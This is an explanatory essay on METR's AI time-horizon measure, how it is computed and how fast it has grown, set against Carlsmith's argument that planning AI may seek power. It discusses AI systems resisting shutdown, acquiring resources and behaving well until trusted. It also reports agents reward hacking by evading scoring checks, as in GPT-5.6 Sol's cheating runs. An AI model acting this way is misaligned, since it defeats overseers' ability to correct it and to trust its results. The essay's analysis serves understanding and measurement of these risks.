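# Task length as a measure of AI agents' planning ability

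## What the power-seeking argument means by agentic planning

An AI agent's time horizon measures how long a task the agent can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person an hour. METR, a research organization that tests advanced AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express what AI can do in terms of what people can do. The time horizon of the best agents has doubled every several months, and people often cite that growth as evidence that AI systems can now plan.

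The conclusion of the power-seeking argument in AI safety is that AI systems able to plan may seek power in ways nobody intended, and that humanity could permanently lose control of its future as a result. Whether AI agents can plan therefore matters a great deal to the argument.

### The six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out the argument as six claims about what will happen by 2070. Each claim is conditional on the earlier ones.

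1. People will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways, and do enormous damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth in total).
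5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically lowers how good humanity's future can be.

Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities of 65 percent to the first premise, 80 percent to the second if the first holds, and 40 percent to the third if both hold. Including the remaining premises, he estimated about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and he raised that estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

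Premises three and four depend on the idea of instrumental convergence. Money, computing resources, influence and not being switched off all help with nearly any objective, so a system that plans well toward the wrong objective will by default have some reason to seek them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms when it should also supply town B. This is harmful, but people can notice it and fix it. The problem would be of a different kind if the system also hacked into extra computers to do its job better, or resisted engineers' attempts to disconnect it.

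Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation and disputes it at this point. Money would serve many of a person's goals, yet most people would not rob a bank for it, because they also care about fairness and about others. Similarly, the argument must show that an AI system would want power enough to accept the disempowerment of humanity, not just that power would be useful to it. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish this. Carlsmith has moved some way in the same direction. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith wrote that earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague, and that one has to weigh all of an AI system's options and motivations, including how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. Evidence about time horizons can't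 settle this dispute about what a planner would choose, because it could show at most that the planner exists.

### Taking the definition apart

Two of the three properties in the first premise are advanced capability and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It has strategic awareness if the models it plans with are good enough to represent what gaining or losing power would do. To test for this, Carlsmith asks what would happen if the system had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

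Time horizons are supposed to be evidence about the remaining property, agentic planning. In Carlsmith's definition, a system does agentic planning when it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and bases those plans on "models of the world". Carlsmith has in mind a familiar kind of human thinking, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it.

Agentic planning requires a system to form a plan, by comparing possible courses of action by where they lead and picking one, and then to execute it. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify on that ground alone, since it may not be choosing its words in order to bring anything about. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith drew further distinctions. A system can have the ability to plan while something other than planning drives its behavior, and even a system that acts on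 a plan may drop it halfway because other priorities take over. Carlsmith calls the quality that prevents this "adequate execution coherence".

The definition doesn't mention revising the plan after a setback, but executing a plan seems to require it. A traveler who keeps standing at the gate after the flight is canceled is no longer executing a plan to reach San Francisco in any meaningful sense. The plan also depends on a model of the world, because to revise it the traveler has to know what causes what, for example that a train will also get there but will take days. The model can be narrow. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an agentic planner, although it models only the board.

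The last part of the definition is the objective, which is what the plan is for. The objective need not be simple or long-term, and the system need not write it down as a formula. The system also need not have objectives all the time. Carlsmith allows that something can be a planner "once it is given a task" and have no ongoing aims before that, though this leaves open whether such a planner is the dangerous kind.

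Carlsmith also doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the system, as long as what happens there is close enough to this kind of planning that people can predict the system's behavior by assuming it plans. A thermostat and a ball rolling downhill don't meet this standard. Because the standard depends on prediction, it suits arguments from test results. But it can still be hard to tell whether a system plans. Carlsmith wrote that language models like GPT-3, the strongest of their day, might do something like agentic planning as they generate text, and that the text need not reveal whether they do.

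### A property and a number

In the first premise, agentic planning is a property that a system has or lacks, whereas a time horizon is a number of minutes or hours. The definition doesn't mention length of time, and Carlsmith's examples suggest that length is a poor guide to whether a system has the property. AlphaGo qualifies, though it never does anything longer than a game of Go. AlphaStar carried out long and complicated strategies in the video game StarCraft, but Carlsmith could not say whether it was acting in light of the long-term consequences of its moves.

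Inferring agentic planning from task length requires a threshold length, and Carlsmith doesn't give one. Carlsmith also grants that resemblance to human planning comes in degrees and along several dimensions, such as how flexible the plans are and how sophisticated the models behind them are. Task length is a single number, so it could at best track some blend of these.

### Long spans and fields that bring power

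Planning limited to a few minutes or to a board game would satisfy the definition without threatening anyone. The argument's later premises require planning that goes beyond these limits.

Seeking power usually has drawbacks now and benefits later. A system that cares only about the near future therefore has little reason to do it. In Carlsmith's example of a coding task due in ten minutes, extra computing power might help in principle, but the system may not have time to steal it. Systems that plan toward distant outcomes have time to acquire power and use it, and they have more reason to accept temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people trust and deploy them. No planning horizon is safe, however, because a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

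Confusingly, Carlsmith's term for how far ahead a system's concern reaches is also "time horizon". That is a fact about the system's motivation, and METR's time horizon is a fact about the length of the tasks it can complete. An agent could finish in an hour a job that takes a person a week, and care about nothing beyond the end of the job. (Below, "time horizon" always means METR's measure.)

The fields in which a system is competent matter mostly for premise five. Carlsmith compares a system skilled at one kind of scientific research with one that is also good at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy. The specialist seems about as useful for curing cancer and much less dangerous. But narrow skill doesn't guarantee safety, since a system very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely without being good at anything else. METR measures time horizons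 mostly on software tasks, which are a small part of the work people do for a living but are close to two of the fields on Carlsmith's list, engineering and hacking.

Premise two depends on planning in a different way. Carlsmith expects people to build planners mainly because planning looks necessary, or at least very helpful, for much of the work they want done. Carlsmith is wary of this reasoning, and has the impression that claims of the form "people use ability Y for task X, so AI will need Y too" have a poor track record. If AI agents turned out to complete very long tasks without much planning, their time horizons would be weak evidence that planners exist, and people would have less reason to build planners. Carlsmith wrote that learning this about the tasks people care about would be "a substantial source of comfort".

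### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies the tools, memory and prompts.

Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of available tools, such as a way to run commands on a computer. The model replies with a command to run. The scaffold runs it, adds the output to a record of the steps so far, and sends the record back to the model, which replies with its next command. This continues until the model replies that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A poor scaffold can make a good model look weak, for example by dropping early findings from the record.

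So a time horizon describes a model and its scaffold together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *METR Time Horizons* data page that METR ran most models in its own scaffold, which it modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview.

Carlsmith describes an automated chief executive made of several parts: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third judges whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into jobs for other systems. None of the parts is trying to run the company, but the system as a whole engages in agentic planning. A model in a loop isn't necessarily a planner, since the loop could run a fixed routine, and Carlsmith allows that a system that only answers questions could be a planner. The loop does make it possible to watch a system act on its plans and encounter problems.

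### Grading AI by the length of the task

The idea of rating AI by how long a task takes people is older than METR's measure. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to stop treating artificial general intelligence as a line that AI either has or hasn't crossed, and proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t per task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognizing objects or answering trivia, a one-hour AGI at exams and short articles, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a startup. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

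Ngo connected length with planning from the beginning, proposing the scale partly because staying coherent over time is very hard, even for people. Ngo expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better than AI at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days", among other things. Ngo had a low opinion of plans on paper and remarked that the best ones often amount to trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, which makes revision the most important part.

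A reader replied under the post that what a person does during a month matters more than the month. Summarizing an enormously long book might take a month and soon be easy for AI, but spending a month inventing a new kind of laser sensor requires developing ideas that exist nowhere else, and the reader doubted that language models would ever manage that without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that tasks of the same length would not all become possible at once, but expected them to do so closer together than one would otherwise guess. The reader's doubt about invention looks much weaker after what AI has since done in research mathematics, but two tasks that take equally long can still make quite different demands.

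METR linked to Ngo's post when it announced its measure in March 2025, but the two measures differ. Ngo's scale is based on whether AI beats time-limited experts on most cognitive tasks. METR times people on particular tasks, mostly in software, and measures how often an agent completes them.

### From long tasks to planning

People already infer planning ability from task length. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith listed a week-long coding project among the jobs that require planning ability and coherent execution, and judged that existing agents already meet many of the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points to research tools that plan and then carry out internet searches. The inference from long time horizons to the kind of planning the power-seeking argument requires has seven steps, each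 of which could fail while the others hold.

1. METR measures the horizon soundly. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction.
2. Human time tracks difficulty, so that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI agents.
3. Longer tasks demand more planning, and an agent can't get through them by doing many short and separate things in a row.
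4. The success rate is high enough. The usual figure is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and someone who abandoned or botched every other plan would not be much of a planner.
5. The result carries beyond software. The current figures in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from over a hundred software tasks, and METR has found that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.
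6. It carries to messy work as well, where goals are unclear, some of the context is hidden, other people are involved and no program can check the answer.
7. The planning serves an objective in the sense the argument needs. In a test, METR hands the agent its task, whereas premises three and four concern systems whose own objectives lead them to do things their designers never intended.

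## How a time horizon is measured

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR collects software tasks, pays skilled people to do them, and records how long each task takes them. It then has the agent attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human completion times. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

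METR wanted a measure that would stay useful as AI systems improved. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and eventually all the systems score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, the METR researcher David Rein said that tracking progress over many years used to mean comparing an old benchmark with a newer one and judging informally how much harder the newer one was. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

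METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, rather than grading tasks by how few people can do them. Rein argued against grading by rarity because AI systems had already become very good at things few people can do, such as problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while still failing at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein suggested that, setting expertise aside, the time a task takes is closer to a measure of how many actions it requires, and so of something like agency, but conceded that this idea is hard to define.

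### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the first suite, TH1, which had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks of about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which it calls "software atomic actions" and which take a person between one and 30 seconds each.

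In one of the shortest tasks, the person or agent gets four file names and has to identify the shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run). This takes a person three seconds. In a 56-minute task, they get data in one format and examples of the same kind of data in another, and have to write a program that converts the first format into the second. They have to work out the conversion rules from the examples. One of the eight-hour tasks starts with a working program that tests trading strategies on past data. The person or agent has to make it run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, without breaking its existing features.

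Rein gave AXRP three reasons for concentrating on software. The catastrophes that most worry METR depend on AI skill in programming, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also put much of their effort into these fields, though Rein granted that this could make AI look more capable than it is in other fields. Finally, results in these fields are easy to check, whereas it is hard to write a program to judge whether a short story is good.

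A program scores the result of every task in TH1, so the suite consists of tasks that are easy to check. Each HCAST task comes with some starting files and instructions, which are usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that a person completed each task at least once, which showed that the instructions were sufficient.

The suite includes very short tasks because GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models from 2019 and 2020, could not do longer ones. METR wrote 71 of these short tasks without running any model on them, to avoid favoring any model, and dropped five that more than one person had failed. The suite has few tasks that take people between about 30 seconds and four minutes, so horizons in that range are harder to measure.

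METR has changed the suite twice. In its January 2026 release notes for TH1.1, METR (2026) reported revising 53 tasks, removing 15, and adding 73, all from HCAST, which brought the total to 228. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing instructions, errors in their scoring programs, or loopholes that made them easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

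A time horizon depends on the suite of tasks used to measure it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 minutes on TH1.1. METR also changed the software it used to run the tests, but it attributes most of the differences in horizons between the two suites to the change of tasks and to chance.

By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), TH1.1 was "nearly saturated", meaning that the best agents could already do most of it. METR's next update, TH2, followed in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on skills relevant to AI research. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that people would need far longer to finish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable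 Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

### Timing people

METR calls the people who do the tasks baseliners. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For TH1 they made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST tasks they worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

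METR handled the other two sources differently. It gave everyone who attempted a RE-Bench task eight hours to get the best score they could. It therefore set the human time for these tasks at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for agents. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark. METR timed its own employees on the very short tasks using a web page built for the purpose, because a few seconds of fumbling would badly distort the time for a two-second answer.

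METR estimates how long a task takes humans by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people finish in one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. One person may take several times as long as another, and the geometric mean keeps a single slow person from dominating the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the geometric mean also predicts AI models' success better than the ordinary average does.

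METR leaves out baseliners' failed attempts. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Rein argued on AXRP that failures are less informative than successes. The baseliner may never have used a tool that the task requires, the test equipment may have broken, or the baseliner may have gotten bored. The bonuses made failures even less informative, since a baseliner who expected to fail could earn more by quitting early and moving on to another task.

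Some people fail because the task is hard, so leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR acknowledges that this probably makes AI horizons look shorter too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

METR also computed a time horizon for the baseliners as if they were an AI model. It came to about an hour and a half, even though METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons it set the failures aside. For 21 of the HCAST tasks in TH1, METR had no usable times from baseliners, so its researchers estimated the human time from trial runs and similar tasks.

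### Running the agents

Before it tests a new model, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems that have nothing to do with the model's ability. The simplest scaffold that METR used for TH1 has the model issue one command at a time and returns the result, as in the repair of a crashing program. Another, Triframe, tells the model to write a plan at each step, so the agent writes plans partly because of the scaffold. The model then proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and Triframe runs the one with the highest average.

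METR then runs the agent on every task in the main suite, now six times per task, compared with about eight for TH1. Each run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). In September 2025, Rein said the token limit was something like eight million, and estimated that a run on one of the longer tasks still cost at least ten times less than hiring an expert. A full measurement requires about 1,000 runs. METR says these should take about a day in theory, but equipment failures and faulty tasks usually stretch the process to a week or two.

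Each run counts as a success or a failure. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks that give a partial score, METR sets a pass mark, which on HCAST tasks is the same target the baseliners had to reach.

METR also checks for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. One RE-Bench task, for example, is to build a model that predicts text without using certain standard functions, and some agents have called those functions indirectly, in ways the scoring program can't detect. METR uses keyword searches, language models and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Several people then review those runs, and METR changes the scores where necessary.

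The scoring of cheating runs can greatly change the measured horizon. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours counting cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours counting them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher figure means little, because METR warns that TH1.1 can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The lower figure could be too low, since an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

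### Fitting the curve

At this point METR has a human time for every task, and a list of successes and failures for the agent on every task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The formula for this success curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task with human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so p(t) is one half.

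*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* writes the formula differently, as p = σ(b × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The two versions are equivalent because e^(−b(log h − log t)) equals (t/h)^b. The second version shows that the curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so only ratios matter. Going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10.

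The method comes from psychological testing, where researchers use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each person from the same set of answers. METR instead fixes the difficulty of each task in advance, as the logarithm of its human time, and estimates only h and b for each agent. This gives a result in minutes and hours instead of on an abstract ability scale, and one agent's horizon doesn't depend on how other agents did. The method assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) relax this assumption in an alternative fit in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

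METR also gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other. For instance, HCAST includes a family of tasks about making crossword puzzles, and an agent that can make one size of puzzle can probably make another. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### GPT-5 as a worked example

GPT-5's 50% horizon on TH1 was 137 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* relayed both figures from METR's report on the model. The curve has two unknowns, so these figures determine it.

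Setting t to 25 and p(t) to 0.8 gives (25/137)^b = 0.25. Taking logarithms of both sides gives b = ln(0.25) / ln(25/137) = (−1.386) / (−1.701), or about 0.81. For a task that takes a person eight hours, t is 480 minutes and t/h is about 3.50. Raising 3.50 to the power 0.81 gives about 2.76, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.76), or about 27 percent.

On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 98 percent chance of completing a one-minute task, 66 percent for a one-hour task and 39 percent for a four-hour task. Each time the human completion time doubles, the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) fall by about 43 percent, because 2^(−0.81) is about 0.57. This is a gentle slope. An agent with the same 50% horizon but a steepness of 2 would have an 80% horizon of about 68 minutes and succeed on only about 8 percent of eight-hour tasks.

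Two agents with the same 50% time horizon can differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks and how often they complete much longer ones.

### Common misreadings

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work by itself. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, for example, refers to the time that people took. On tasks that agents complete, METR explains, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a whole program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes, and an agent that ran for two days on a job would not necessarily have a two-day horizon.

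An agent can complete some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail some shorter ones. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes on TH1 but succeeded at several tasks that took people more than four hours. The curve for GPT-5 predicts failure on about a third of one-hour tasks, which are much shorter than its horizon.

An agent with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time, at others only sometimes, and at others never. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would therefore help with some of its failures, but many of them come from tasks that it consistently fails.

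The human baseliners are experts in their field but new to the particular task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

METR saw how large this gap can be when it asked baseliners to fix problems in its own software. In one case a program crashed because a folder for its output didn't exist. A person who maintained the software fixed it in five minutes, and a baseliner took 81. Across the four problems that both groups attempted, the maintainers were five to 18 times faster. The AI agents METR tried on these problems succeeded about as often as one would expect from the baseliners' times, and much less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times.

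If the same ratio held for every task in the suite, a two-hour horizon would correspond to between 7 and 24 minutes of work by a person who knows the project well. The real gap is probably smaller, since METR designs most of its tasks to need little background. Still, in the 50 recorded attempts that METR staff watched, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

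For similar reasons, an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that an agent could take over an employee's eight-hour workday. Employees rely on months of accumulated context and on dealings with colleagues, and a program couldn't score much of what they produce.

### One task as a coherent unit

METR requires each task to be a self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Without this rule, an agent that can solve one-hour math problems could solve a thousand of them in a row and seem to have completed a 1,000-hour task. Under the rule, the thousand problems count as separate one-hour tasks.

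METR applies the same reasoning to a search for needles in a haystack of ten million words. One person might need weeks, but a hundred people, or a hundred copies of an AI model, could each search a hundredth of the haystack. A reader of Ngo's proposal suggested summarizing an enormously long book as a month-long task that AI might soon find easy. That task would largely fail the test too, because many people could each summarize a chapter.

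METR sees a typical task of several hours as similar to repairing a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such work is hard to divide among workers because each step depends on the result of the last.

The rule leaves room for judgment, since METR has to decide what counts as trivial splitting. A task can also be hard to split for reasons that have little to do with needing many steps. Rein described to AXRP a task that involves finding two inputs that produce the same code under an altered version of MD5, an old method for turning any file into a short code. Experts have published attacks on the original method, and most of the challenge is knowing which one applies and understanding it well enough to adapt it. Rein thought this task depended more on expertise than on sequences of actions,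 and believed that METR had estimated its length without timing anyone.

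## How fast the measured horizon has grown

In 2019 GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. By November 2026 the best agents could do tasks that take a person about a working week. Over the whole period the horizon has doubled at fairly regular intervals. People disagree about how long a doubling takes now, whether that time is still getting shorter, and how far ahead to trust the trend.

### The record up to early 2026

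METR re-tested 14 models when it released TH1.1 in January 2026. The table below shows six of them, plus the older GPT-2 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6. METR would have had to change the scaffold substantially to run GPT-2 on TH1.1, so the GPT-2 figure comes from TH1, as reported in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR.

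| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
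| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Growth has been faster among the later models. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon grew about seventeenfold in a little under two years, doubling every 174 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it grew a little more than fivefold in nine months, doubling every 113 days. Opus 4.6 then more than doubled Opus 4.5's horizon in two and a half months. This last increase is the least certain because the two models' intervals overlap a lot.

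METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete account of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and publishes a horizon only once a model is public. In May 2026 it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. The trend therefore covers only the models METR had the time and access to measure, and it can lag behind the models developers have in-house.

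### Why the doubling times differ

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon plotted against the model's release date. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this plot, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. The estimated doubling time depends on which years the line covers and which task suite is used to measure the horizons.

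| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 figures for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter for later starting years. In August 2025, before Opus 4.5 came out, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted the same pattern in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimating a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025 up to then, around 185 for 2024, and around 210 historically.

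The estimated growth rate also depends on the task suite. When METR switched to TH1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, although AI itself had not changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid criteria for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity.

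The full-period figure didn't change, probably because the horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 stayed the same and because shifts of this size have little effect on a trend that rises from seconds to hours.

METR fits these lines to very few models. TH1.1 had 11 that counted as state of the art, compared with 17 for TH1, and fewer still came out after 2023. METR gives no interval for the two figures in the bottom row, and the 89-day figure deserves particular caution. Uncertainty in the human times matters less, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for it changes the doubling times by less than 10 percent.

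Forecasts depend heavily on the choice among these doubling times. A five-hour horizon would grow in one year to about 18 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 35 hours at 131 days, and 86 hours at 89 days.

### The ceiling of TH1.1

METR can estimate an agent's 50% horizon well only if the suite contains enough tasks around that length, some that the agent completes and some that it fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a person eight hours or more. When an agent completes most of these, METR has to extend the agent's success curve past the longest tasks to find where it crosses 50%.

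A rough calculation with the formula for the success curve shows how sensitive the horizon then is to small changes in the success rate. Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so that its horizon is 16 hours. If the curve is as steep as GPT-5's was on TH1, a success rate of 60 percent on those tasks would instead mean a horizon of about 26 hours, 70 percent would mean 46 hours, 80 percent 89 hours, and 90 percent about 240 hours. In a group of 20 tasks, two extra successes raise the rate by 10 percentage points, so a few tasks can change the horizon by a factor of two or more.

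Adding long tasks narrowed the interval at first. For Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. For Opus 4.6, however, it was more than five times the estimate. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR had guessed many of the human times for the long tasks. She also found it hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

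On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, beyond the 16-hour mark, and posted its warning about measurements above that length. From then on, the chart could show that a model had passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper bound on its abilities, but did not find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR concluded that the results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. It still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

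For a few months in mid-2026, the claim that progress was on trend rested partly on judgment, because the test used to establish the trend could no longer measure the newest models.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into the same limit. The measured horizon was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and about 71 hours under a third treatment of the same runs.

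Had the horizon grown on trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, four months later it would have been about 18 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, or about 31 hours at 89 days. The strict count puts GPT-5.6 Sol below that range, and the other two put it well above. Because the result could suggest either a slowdown or an enormous leap depending on the scoring rule, it is weak evidence of either.

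The spread is so wide because the ceiling amplifies the effect of the cheating. If the suite had many tasks too long for the agent, a handful of disputed runs would change the horizon only somewhat. But when the agent already succeeds at most of the long tasks, the scoring of those runs determines whether the curve crosses 50 percent within the suite's range of task lengths or far beyond it. If the agent cheats mostly when it is stuck, dropping those runs would also introduce bias, by removing some of the tasks it found hardest.

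### The November 2026 update

METR addressed the ceiling on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues presented results that include TH2's much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites two figures from The Information, a technology news outlet. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If the first figure refers to the usual 50% horizon, that horizon is about 40 hours.

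A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or a tenfold increase each year. That growth is slower than the 89-day doubling time that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024 and faster than the 131 days it gave for models since 2023. The gap between 89 and 110 days is not good evidence of a slowdown, because the move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the doubling time by a similar amount, about a fifth, with no change in the models.

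METR's March 2025 paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In covering the update, Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling about every four months, which is closer to the rate since 2023 or 2024. Anyone who takes four months as the original finding will wrongly conclude that the rate has hardly changed.

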